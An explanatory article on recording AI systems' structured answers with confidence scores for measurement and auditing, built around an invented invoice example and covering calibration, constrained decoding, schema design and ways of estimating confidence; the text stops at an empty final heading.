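# Recording the answers and confidence of AI systems so that they can be measured and audited

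## What does it mean to record an AI system's answer and its confidence?

Many organisations now have AI systems return answers in a fixed format that other software can read. Each answer comes with a number, called the system's confidence, that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. A confidence record contains the answer, its confidence, how the system produced them and, once somebody has checked, whether the answer was right. Organisations keep these records to find out how good a system is, to decide which answers a person should look at, and to help reconstruct what happened when an answer turns out to be wrong.

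Invoice reading is a typical case. A company receives invoices from its suppliers as scans and PDF files, an AI system reads each one and returns the vendor, the date and the total, and accounting software pays the bill. Suppose that one invoice comes from an invented supplier, Lindqvist Paper, with the date printed as 04/03/2026 and the total as 1.250,00 euros. In ordinary prose the system's answer might run:

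> This is an invoice from Lindqvist Paper for €1,250.00 including tax. It seems to be dated 4 March 2026, but the way the date is written leaves some doubt.

The same answer as a short structured record:

```
{
  "vendor": {"value": "Lindqvist Paper", "confidence": 0.98},
  "date":   {"value": "2026-03-04",      "confidence": 0.70},
  "total":  {"value": 1250.00,           "confidence": 0.95}
}
```

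A clerk would probably prefer the first version, but accounting software would have to find the total inside a sentence, work out that the doubt concerns only the date, and somehow compare "some room for doubt" with whatever wording came back for the next invoice. The second version is structured output, here in JSON, a plain-text notation that programs use to exchange data. Banks already work with records of this kind. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a paper from the Singapore bank OCBC, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instruct their models to return the exact printed text and a whole-number confidence score from 0 to 100 for every invoice field on the page.

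When the answer is recorded in named fields, a company can score the system automatically. Someone works out the correct vendor, date and total for a few hundred invoices, and a program compares the system's fields with these one by one. The comparison can be very literal. The main score in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives no points for "United States" where the reference answer is "American". The test's builders therefore have to decide beforehand which differences count. Jin and colleagues treat two amounts as equal if they differ by no more than half a cent, and ignore accents, capitals and punctuation in names.

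The company can repeat the test after every change to the system. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) recommends using a fixed set of invoices, so that any drift shows up on the same material. Even without known answers, tracking the confidence numbers over time provides some information. Ragsdale points out in *Introducing Confidence Scores*, an article for the document-processing company LandingAI, that a sudden drop in confidence for one type of document can be an early sign of a new template or poor scans.

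Confidence also lets software sort answers for review. The file-storage company Box, in its documentation on *confidence level*, suggests accepting values with a score of 0.90 or more, verifying those from 0.70 to 0.89, and reviewing anything lower. Under that rule, the software would accept the Lindqvist vendor and total, and a person would verify the date. Passing a doubtful answer to a person or a stronger model is called escalation. Box offers its thresholds only as a starting point, since a score of 0.70 may be enough for tagging files in a library but not for financial data from an invoice. Software that expects English notation might also misread the Lindqvist total, 1.250,00, as 1.25. ABBYY, another supplier of document software, shows a total in the same European notation, with a confidence of 62 out of 100 and a flag for human verification.

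### The basic terms

The system in the example is probably built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "un", "believ" and "able" as an example. At each step, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, called the token probability. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step with the longer text.

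Developers train such a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model makes these predictions repeatedly on a large text collection, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Post-training then adapts it to follow instructions and human preferences. This second stage matters for confidence because it changes both the probabilities the model assigns and how it writes about its own certainty.

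A schema formally defines the format of an answer by specifying which fields exist, what type each one is and which values it may take. For the invoice, the schema might require a date in year-month-day order, a total that is a number, and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each field. Providers can enforce a schema while the model is generating by blocking every token that would break it.

Confidence is a number meant to give the probability that a particular answer is correct. If the model itself wrote the 0.95 beside the Lindqvist total, token by token as it wrote the total, that number is stated confidence. A token probability is how likely the characters "1250.00" are as the next piece of text, whereas the company wants to know how likely it is that the invoice comes to 1,250 euros. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn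 against treating stated confidence and token probability as interchangeable, since one can be reliable in a model where the other is not.

Abstention means declining to answer. If a coffee stain covers the total on a receipt, the best record leaves that field empty, but the schema has to allow this. OpenAI's guide *structured outputs* warns that a model will try to fill the schema even when the input has nothing to do with it, and may then invent the contents. Given a holiday photograph, it could return a vendor, a date and a total. OpenAI suggests explicitly telling the model to return empty values in such cases.

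Designers also have to decide what an empty field means. Jin and colleagues have the model leave out any field that is absent from the page, without giving a confidence for the omission. A missing due date may therefore mean that the invoice has none or that the model missed it. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* describes a different approach for tables, where an empty cell has its own confidence score, and a high score means that the cell is probably empty on the page too.

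### Calibration and discrimination

A system is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.80 are right. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so it can't be judged from the Lindqvist total and its 0.95 confidence alone, because that total is either right or wrong. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A system that is right only half the time is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer a confidence of 0.50.

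An AI system is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right. A developer described an extreme case in *Structured Output Confidence Score*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The developer had added a field to a schema for the model's confidence, from 0 to 100, and the model sometimes returned 100 when given gibberish. This is one person's anecdote and doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that adding a confidence field to a schema doesn't guarantee a useful number.

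Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves. A system can have either property without the other, as two invented systems with 100 invoice totals each illustrate:

- System A attaches 0.99 to the 80 totals that it read correctly and 0.95 to the 20 that it misread.
- System B attaches 0.80 to all 100 totals and reads 80 of them correctly.

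System A discriminates perfectly, and a company that happened to set its threshold at 0.97 would catch all 20 errors. But its calibration is poor. Its scores imply about two errors in the hundred totals, and every total scored at 0.95 is wrong. At the threshold of 0.90 that Box suggests for its own scores, all 20 wrong totals would pass without review.

System B is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. The accounts department can use its number to estimate how many errors to expect, but not to locate them. If the department has time to check 20 invoices, using the number to choose them would work no better than picking them at random.

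The two faults also differ in how well a company can correct them afterwards. With enough invoices whose totals are known, it could measure how often System A is right when it reports 0.99 or 0.95, and replace those numbers with the measured rates. Replacing the numbers would not help with System B, because a rule that uses only the confidence cannot distinguish one of System B's answers from another.

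### Valid form, correct content, meaningful confidence

A record like the one for Lindqvist Paper can support the claims that the answer has the right form, that it is correct, and that the confidence matches how often such answers are correct. None of these claims implies the next, and each needs different evidence.

A program can check the form without seeing the invoice. It only has to confirm that the fields are there, that the date is a date and that the total is a number. If the invoice lists a subtotal of 1,050.42 euros before tax and the system returns this figure as the total, the record has the correct form, but the company underpays its supplier. In *Structured outputs*, Google tells developers to prepare for output that complies with the schema but has the wrong meaning. Singh and colleagues give the example of a musician whose occupation is returned as "American country music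 artist" when the source supports only "country music artist". Validators accept this answer because the JSON is valid and the field holds text.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes parseability, the quality of being readable by software, as "a transport property, not a task-success metric". The paper recommends that companies keep a separate count of answers that pass validation but are wrong, since an error report based on validation alone would miss them. Validation can also reject correct answers. For example, "About €1,250" is a correct reading of the Lindqvist total, but a schema that requires a number would reject it.

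To confirm that a total is correct, someone needs the invoice or a trusted figure from another source, such as the purchase order. Even then, they know almost nothing about whether 0.95 was the right confidence to record, because a system that writes 0.95 beside every total will still get many of them right. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a particular total is correct either, since about one in twenty totals marked 0.95 will be wrong even if the system is well calibrated.

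The third claim therefore requires many records, each with a known right answer, and a number that its maker intends as a probability. Suppliers differ on whether their scores are probabilities. Microsoft says that a prediction with a field confidence of 0.95 is likely to be correct 19 times out of 20. Ragsdale writes that a LandingAI score of 0.80 does not mean an 80% chance of being right, only less certainty than 0.95. Both companies use a scale from 0 to 1, so their scores would look the same in a database.

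Even one supplier's confidence number can have a narrower meaning than it appears to. For models that customers train on their own documents, Microsoft says that field confidence concerns the value's position on the page, and advises customers to consider the confidence of the text recognition as well. In the invoice example, a system might locate the total correctly and with high confidence, but still misread a digit. A company that stores the number without the name and version of the service that produced it may be unable to tell later what the number was supposed to mean. Box advises its customers to track how often their high-confidence values are correct and to adjust their thresholds accordingly, which is sensible whatever the supplier promises.

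### Measurement and accountability

The records serve two purposes, measurement and auditing, and a company can succeed at one and fail at the other. A company measures the system to find out how many invoice totals it gets right and how far anyone can rely on its confidence. These are averages over many invoices, so a well-chosen sample with known answers is enough to estimate them.

Accountability is about particular decisions and the people who answer for them. Suppose the company pays Lindqvist Paper 12,500 euros instead of 1,250. An auditor investigating the payment needs to know what the system returned for this invoice and with what confidence, whether a person saw it before the payment went out, and who decided that this level of confidence was enough to pay on. Knowing that the system reads 99% of totals correctly helps little. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) write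 in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that accountability requires identifiable actors, ways to question them and hold them responsible, the possibility of consequences, and records that make actions and their justifications traceable. They define traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. They note that published evaluations concentrate on aggregate results and leave out how an organisation chose a model, configured it and approved its use.

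The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* likewise asks those who build or operate AI systems to ensure traceability, so that others can analyse the outputs and get answers to their questions. It distinguishes accountability from liability, which concerns adverse legal consequences. For example, a company may have to explain a payment even if no one can sue over it.

Good measurements cannot replace a missing record, and keeping a complete file on every invoice does not make the system's readings more accurate. Both matter when a confidence threshold is used to decide which answers people review. Ragsdale observes that telling a regulator "the model returned this value" explains nothing, while saying that the confidence was high and that people review answers below a set threshold is the beginning of an explanation. The strength of that explanation depends on measurement, because a threshold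 of 0.90 is hard to defend if nobody has checked how often answers above it are right.

Jin and colleagues write that, for a bank, a single wrong amount that passes automatically is a critical financial and compliance error, and that audit departments expect the bank to trace every automatic approval to a justifiable cause. Whether a company can do this depends largely on what it kept at the time. Box, for example, returns confidence scores in its service's response but does not save or log them, so a customer who wants to show later which score a payment was based on has to store it when it arrives.

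## How is a model made to answer in a fixed format, and what does that guarantee?

To get a structured record from a model, a developer can ask for the format in the prompt, check the output and try again if the format is wrong, or use constrained decoding, which prevents the model from writing anything outside the format. Even constrained decoding, the strongest of these methods, guarantees only the form of the answer.

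### Asking and retrying

The simplest method is to describe the schema in the prompt, perhaps with an example record, and tell the model to return nothing else. Models follow such instructions inconsistently. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (*The Format Tax*, 2026) asked six open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) for answers in JSON and three other formats, and only 55.7% of the outputs were valid. The documentation of LLMR, an R package for calling language models, lists typical faults, such as extra text around the JSON or a list where the program expects a single value. Many providers also offer a JSON mode, which makes the output valid JSON but doesn't make it follow a particular schema. The model might then put the vendor in a field called "supplier", where the accounting software won't look for it.

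A program can also check each output against the schema and call the model again if the check fails. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, which promotes constrained decoding, describes such retries as expensive, slow and not guaranteed to succeed. If attempts failed independently at the rate Lee and colleagues measured, about 9% of requests would still have no valid answer after three tries. The true figure is probably higher, because failures probably cluster on difficult inputs.

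One advantage of retrying is that it preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid answers, as *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains. The method draws complete outputs until one is valid, so it becomes impractically slow when the model rarely produces a valid output.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding changes the token probabilities before the software picks each token:

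1. Before generation starts, the software translates the schema into rules about text. For a simple record, these can take the form of a regular expression, a pattern such as "four digits". A program can run this pattern as a state machine, which lists the characters allowed at each position and the position that each one leads to. Structures that nest to any depth need a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building a text from parts that may contain further parts.
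2. While the model writes, a parser tracks how far the text has got in these rules. After `{"year": ` the next character must be a digit, and after four digits it must be a closing brace.
3. The software works out which tokens could come next without ruling out a valid ending. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, a step known as masking.
4. It divides each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. It then picks a token and returns to step 2.

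Outlines, a library from the company .txt, turns a JSON schema into a regular expression, as Kurt shows in *Say What You Mean* (2024).

The model's tokens do not match the units of the grammar, which makes masking harder. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language for logical formulas. The model has written an opening bracket and the letters "bv", which could still become "bvand", "bvlshr" or "bvor". The parser cannot advance until the operator is complete. A separate component, the lexer, therefore tracks progress inside the unfinished word and allows only letters that continue one of these three operators.

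Constrained decoding tools do much of their work in advance to save time, and their quality varies. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) presents a tool written in 800 lines of Python and reports that other tools often crash or produce incorrect output. JSONSchemaBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested six tools on about 10,000 schemas from real use. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the benchmark as finding that constrained decoding could speed up generation and improve accuracy, but that the tools differed substantially in which advanced schema features they supported.

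### Why a schema needs an "unknown" option

Suppose a model has to fill in the year from a worn receipt. Each possible answer is a single token, and the schema allows only a year.

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| "unknown" | 0.5 | 0 |
| "2024" | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "2023" | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The software removes "unknown", the answer the model favoured, and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.5. The model then appears to be 60% sure of 2024.

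The arithmetic is correct, since 2024 has a probability of 0.6 if the answer must be a year. But the company wants to know whether the receipt is from 2024, and the record doesn't mention that condition. A model that began with 0.6 for 2024, 0.4 for 2023 and nothing for "unknown" would produce the same result. The two cases differ only in how much probability the model gave to the permitted answers before masking, which is 0.5 for the worn receipt and 1 for the other. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity the feasible mass, and shows that it determines how much masking distorts the output and that the distortion accumulates as the model writes.

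The designer can fix this by including the missing answer in the schema. A year field can accept null, JSON's empty value, and a list of document types can include "none of these". If the schema for the receipt allows "unknown", the mask removes nothing and the probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Making the field optional may not work, because some services require every field to be present. According to LLMR's documentation, this is true of Groq, a company that runs open-weight models for developers, so the designer has to include an explicit value for "unknown" in the field.

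Lijin, in *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence* (2025), objects that designers cannot foresee every kind of failure. For example, a model might read seven of the eight items on a receipt and be unsure of the last. Lijin also warns that the more a prompt discusses errors, the more often the model will return an error. A company can test for this by counting how often the system answers "unknown" on documents where the answer is legible.

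Decision models also need an "unknown" option, because they spread their probabilities over only the options the caller lists. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) describes such a list as the simplest possible constrained grammar.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

In answers longer than one token, masking can also distort the relative probabilities of the answers that the schema allows. Park and colleagues show this with a grammar that permits the string 00000 and any five-digit string of zeros and ones that starts with 1. They asked Mixtral, an open-weight model, for a string ending in 1. It gave such a string about 90% of the time without the grammar, but 30% of the time when masking enforced the grammar.

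Özgü and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model for which 0 and 1 are equally likely at every position. The grammar allows 17 strings, 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings that start with 1, so each should appear with probability 1/17. The mask checks only whether a first digit can lead to a valid string. Both digits can, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. The only valid string that starts with 0 is 00000, so it appears half the time, and the other 16 strings share the remaining half.

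Grammar-aligned decoding tries to restore the correct proportions. It multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would produce valid text. After a 0, this chance is 1/16, because the next four digits must all be zeros. After a 1, the chance is 1. The weights for the first digit are therefore 1/32 for 0 and 16/32 for 1, which gives 00000 its proper probability of 1/17.

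A real model has too many possible continuations to add up, so these chances can't be calculated exactly. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates them by generating text repeatedly. It starts by treating every permitted token as certain to lead to valid text, then lowers that estimate as it samples and finds how much of the probability leads to invalid text. Özgü and colleagues found this kind of sampling to be up to 20 times slower than masking. Their alternative trains a small model once for each grammar, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs, to predict whether a text will be valid. This method takes at most 1.25 times as long as masking and reduces a standard measure of the distortion by a factor of four to five on average.

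None of this changes the result for the worn receipt. Grammar-aligned decoding aims to preserve the model's relative probabilities for the answers that the grammar allows, and for the years these are still 0.6 and 0.4. The designer has to change the schema to allow "unknown" as an answer.

### What providers guarantee

OpenAI promises in its guide to structured outputs that responses will always follow the supplied schema, without omitting a required field or using a value outside the permitted list. Software can also detect when a model has refused a request for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reported that a new version of GPT-4o followed complex schemas in 100% of the company's tests, compared with less than 40% for an older GPT-4 model. OpenAI had both trained the new model to understand such schemas better and constrained its output.

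The guarantee has limits. OpenAI's feature supported only part of the JSON Schema standard at launch (Willison, *OpenAI structured outputs*, 2024). According to LLMR's documentation, a length limit or a safety filter can cut a record short, and some services with an OpenAI-compatible interface accept a request for a format without strictly enforcing it.

Singh and colleagues tested three models on 115 meeting transcripts, with and without the provider enforcing the format. Enforcement raised the share of valid records from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but for GPT-5.4 the share fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. The test's limit of 2,048 output tokens may have cut off some records. Even with enforcement, a company needs to validate the records it receives.

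### Does a fixed format lower accuracy?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found large losses on reasoning tasks. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The models answered in ordinary prose, in a format described in the prompt, in JSON mode, or in prose that a second call converted to the required format. The researchers used nine prompt variants to allow for the effects of wording.

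On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, asking for JSON with particular fields reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 75% to 49%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 76% to 49%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's stayed at 89%. Claude 3 Haiku's fell the most, from 87% to 23%, but about 60% of its JSON answers could not be parsed, so much of that drop may reflect unreadable output rather than bad arithmetic. On classification, JSON mode did about as well as prose and sometimes better. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduced mistakes in choosing one.

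Kurt, whose company makes Outlines and so has a commercial interest in constrained decoding, replied that the comparison was unfair. One JSON-mode prompt included an instruction to use "the tool" but didn't describe the tool or mention JSON. The study also used another AI model to extract answers from prose. When Kurt rescored one set of the study's recorded answers, accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the study's AI model and 61% with a more flexible pattern. These differences came entirely from the method of extracting the answers.

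Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with improved prompts, and constrained decoding came out slightly ahead. Castillo, in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), confirmed that it was as good or better for Llama, but obtained a different result with GPT-4o mini:

| Task | Llama 3 8B, free (Kurt) | Llama 3 8B, constrained (Kurt) | GPT-4o mini, free (Castillo) | GPT-4o mini, constrained (Castillo) |
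|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 77% | 78% | 94% | 93% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 73% | 77% | 92% | 93% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% | 93% | 66% |

Kurt's lead on the last-letter task is six questions out of 150. Castillo's gap on shuffled objects is much larger, at 27 points, but it comes from prompts with three worked examples. Without the examples, the gap was about five points, 95% against 90%.

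Lee and colleagues later separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by giving their six open-weight models the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. Enforcing it raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 points, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy was 61.5% when the models answered freely.

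Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, agree that most of the loss comes from the prompt, but they find that masking itself helps. They also prove that, under certain conditions, masking can't lower the probability of the correct answer. Let P be that probability without masking. At each step of the answer, the feasible mass is the total probability the model gives to the tokens the format allows, and Z is the product of these masses. Masking changes P to P/Z, which is at least P because Z is never more than 1.

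The proof assumes that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and that the schema permits the correct answer. If the worn receipt is from 2024, masking raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.6. But if the correct answer is "unknown", which the schema doesn't permit, masking reduces its probability from 0.5 to zero.

Nguyen and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and found the most consistent gains when the schema also described the answer. For the last-letter task, for example, the schema required an answer of exactly four letters. Such rules improved results by up to 17.4%.

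The two papers also score unreadable answers differently, which probably explains part of their disagreement about masking. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if software cannot extract it in the required format, so masking raises scores by making answers readable. Lee and colleagues try to recover the answer from invalid output, which removes much of that advantage. Nguyen and colleagues' scoring is more relevant to a company whose software would reject invalid records.

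Newer models seem to lose less from format requests. Lee and colleagues found little or no loss in Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. But *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues that newer models seem unaffected only because most tests are too easy for them, and reports a loss of 5.3 points for Claude Opus 4.7 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. An AIME exam has 15 questions, so a few answers could account for a difference of that size.

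Enforcing a format can also make some models much less accurate. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when Lee and colleagues enforced XML, another data format, because it wrote placeholders instead of doing the calculations. This did not happen with JSON. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a test of writing structured data, enforcement raised one model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but lowered that of the much larger Hermes 4 405B from 92.5% to 35.0%.

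Most of these results concern reasoning, while reading an invoice mainly involves finding and copying values. Lee and colleagues caution that simpler extraction tasks may show smaller effects. In Singh and colleagues' test on meeting transcripts, enforcement changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. A company that reads invoices therefore has little reason to avoid enforcement for the sake of accuracy, provided it tests its own model and schema first.

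### Reasoning before the answer

A model writes its output from beginning to end, so reasoning can influence the answer only if it comes first. Tam and colleagues found that in JSON mode, every one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to the last-letter task put the answer field before the reason field. The model had already answered by the time it wrote out the steps. A better schema for such a task puts the reasoning first:

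```
{
  "reasoning": "Ian ends in N, Peter in R, Bernard in D, Stephen in N.",
  "answer": "NRDN"
}
```

By the same logic, a confidence field should come after the answer it refers to.

Reasoning inside a record still has drawbacks. Lijin points out that the model must write quotation marks and line breaks in the special form that JSON requires. *The Constraint Tax* argues that this matters most for models with fewer than three billion parameters, which may need to write out partial results and must then fit them into a structure designed for other software.

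Developers can avoid this by letting the model reason in free text before the constraint applies. Lee and colleagues asked for a free-text answer first, then made a second call to convert it to the fixed format. Accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. This method used roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model produce a hidden reasoning trace before a structured answer gave an average gain of 9.2 points, but accuracy fell significantly in 11 comparisons.

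Reddy and colleagues had models write an unconstrained draft, then generate the constrained answer with the draft in context. For a one-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of GSM8K answers that were both valid and correct from 15.24% to 39.0%. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a single call. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches on the constraint. In the group's later experiments, this method added fewer than 15 tokens.

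### Valid records with wrong values

JSONSchemaBench mainly measures how many schemas a tool can handle and how fast it runs. Newer benchmarks also compare the values in the output with known answers. Singh and colleagues tested 21 models on passages of text, scanned documents and meetings, all supplied as written transcripts. The best model on each type of source got 83.0% of values right for text, 67.2% for scans and 23.7% for meetings. On text, GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.97% of its records, but only 48.6% of them were correct in every field. In one meeting, the participants described a target market aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35".

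The scoring is strict, since even a list in the wrong order counts as an error. The company behind the benchmark has its own model in the ranking, though not in first place. Even so, the results show that passing a schema check is weak evidence that the values are right.

Lijin gives the example of a grocery receipt that lists 0.46 units of bananas at $0.69 per unit. Using OpenAI's structured outputs, GPT-5.2 returned a quantity of 1 and a price of $0.32. When the same model answered in free text, it got both right. Lijin works for Boundary, which makes BAML, a rival tool that extracts structured data from free-text answers.

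The published code also shows that only the free-text prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning, and that the schema accepted decimal quantities, so the constraint did not rule out 0.46. This single receipt therefore cannot show that constrained decoding caused the error. Lijin later narrowed the claim, writing that constrained decoding does not always produce bad output but makes it easy to believe that the output is good.

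The banana record would be hard to catch automatically. It passes the schema check, and it would also pass a check that multiplies price by quantity, because one item at $0.32 gives the printed total of $0.32.

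## Where does a confidence number come from?

Software can get a confidence number from a language model in five main ways. It can ask the model to write the number, ask the model a second question about whether the answer is right, read the token probabilities of the answer, compare several answers to the same question, or train a small program to read the model's internal activations. These methods measure different things and often disagree. The invented figures below illustrate how far apart the results can be for the total on the Lindqvist invoice, which is printed as 1.250,00 and recorded as 1250.00.

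### Five methods

Stated confidence is the method that takes the least computation. The schema gets one more field, and the model fills it in with its confidence when it answers, using a few extra tokens. This works with any model, including closed ones that return only text. For the Lindqvist total, the model writes 0.95.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state a probability with each answer. They used its accuracy on groups of similar questions as the target. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models tuned to follow instructions could state confidence that was better calibrated than the conditional probabilities they assigned to their answers.

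Alternatively, the software can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability that the model gives to the word "True". This is called P(True). Suppose that for the Lindqvist total the model gives 0.76 to "True", 0.19 to "False" and 0.05 to other tokens. The software counts only the two permitted replies, so P(True) is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.19), or 0.80. This method requires a second call to the model and a provider that returns token probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) showed that models can sometimes evaluate their own answers this way.

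The token probabilities of the answer itself require no extra call. Suppose the model writes the total as four tokens:

| Token | "1" | "250" | "." | "00" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The uncertainty is mostly at the second token, where a model that read the printed point as a decimal point would write "." and continue to 1.25. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.58, the model's probability for this exact string. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers usually take the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), which is 0.87 here. This is an average per token, not the probability of the total.

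Token probabilities also depend on wording. If the model is equally likely to write "Lindqvist Paper" or "Lindqvist Paper AB", each version gets only part of the probability, even if the model gives almost none to any other company. P(True) largely avoids this problem because it always measures the probability of the same word, "True".

An answer's token probability also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the token probabilities of fixed answers from five open-weight models on four question sets in different contexts. The average was 0.15 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.73 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the context clearly reversed whether token probability or stated confidence ranked the answers better.

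To measure agreement, the software sends the model the same invoice several times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens, and counts how often each value comes back. Suppose ten readings return "1250.00" four times, "1250" three times and "1.25" three times. The most frequent answer has a share of 0.40 if the software compares the readings as text, but 0.70 if it compares them as amounts. The method needs only text output, but this example takes ten calls. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that agreement among sampled answers was a better signal than stated confidence.

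Free-text answers are harder to compare because the same meaning can be worded in many ways. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, a separate language model classifies two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other. The software then calculates the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread across groups. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) use the example of asking where Charles Babbage was born. Five answers of Cambridge and two of London give an entropy of 0.86 bits.

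For the Lindqvist total, groups of seven and three give an entropy of 0.88 bits. Entropy measures the spread of answers to a question, not the confidence in one of them, so it would be the same whether the company had recorded 1250.00 or 1.25.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, to predict whether the model's answer is right. To train one, a developer runs the model on many questions and stores the activations. A probe can also be trained to predict semantic entropy. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) cites work by Kossen and colleagues showing that such probes can approximate semantic entropy from a single answer, without repeated sampling. But the developer has to train a new probe for each model and needs access to the model's internals, which providers of closed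 models generally don't offer.

### Four numbers for one total

| Method | Calls | Access needed | What it measures | Lindqvist total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | Text | A written claim | 0.95 |
| P(True) | 2 | Token probabilities | The likelihood of the verdict "True" | 0.80 |
| Token probability (geometric mean) | 1 | Token probabilities | The likelihood of a wording | 0.87 |
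| Agreement | 10 | Text | Stability under resampling | 0.70 |
| Probe | 1, after training | Internal activations | Resemblance to activations from earlier answers | (needs training) |

The choice of method can determine whether anyone checks the invoice. Under the thresholds Box suggests for its own scores, the software would accept the total if it used the 0.95, and send it to a person if it used any of the other three numbers.

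None of the four numbers is the true probability that the total is correct. A model can write 0.95 by default, give a wrong answer a high probability because its wording is common, or repeat the same mistake ten times.

### Confidence for a single field

Averaging token probabilities over a whole record would hide uncertainty about one value, because much of a JSON record consists of braces, quotation marks and field names, which the schema fixes and the model predicts almost with certainty. If a record has 30 tokens and all except the four in the Lindqvist total have a probability of 1, the geometric mean is 0.98.

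The solution is to calculate confidence from only the tokens of the value. *llm-structured-confidence*, a Python library, finds the characters of a given value in the JSON text, matches them to the tokens the provider returned, and discards the structural tokens. In an example from its documentation, a model has to put "Morning yoga and meditation session" into one of three categories and chooses "health and wellness", with a confidence of 0.8451 for that field.

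Averaging token probabilities can mislead when the model chooses from a list. Suppose it chooses the category "health and wellness". It gives "health" a probability of 0.60, and "and" and "wellness" each a probability of 1, because no other category starts with "health". The geometric mean of the three is 0.84, but the probability of the category is their product, 0.60, so the product is the better summary here.

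Constrained decoding also changes token probabilities. In the worn receipt example, masking "unknown" raised the probability of "2024" from 0.3 to 0.6. The system in *Native Association* (2026), which reads players' shirt numbers in images, avoids this problem by running the finished record through the model again without the mask. This second pass recovers the original probabilities in about 150 milliseconds, roughly a tenth of the time needed to generate the record. A company that gets token probabilities from a provider should find out whether they were calculated before or after masking.

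The other methods work for single fields too. A schema can include a stated confidence beside each value, as in the Lindqvist record. The same ten readings give an agreement score for each field, so extra fields need no extra calls. P(True) is less convenient, since every field needs its own true-or-false question.

*VERDICT* (2026) calculates confidence from a different set of tokens, those that give each value's position on the page. Its system gives the model all the extracted values at once and asks for their coordinates, so one pass covers every field in the schema. The software then takes the mean, minimum and spread of the token probabilities for each field's coordinates. Low probabilities suggest that the model had trouble finding the evidence.

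### A small comparison from September 2026

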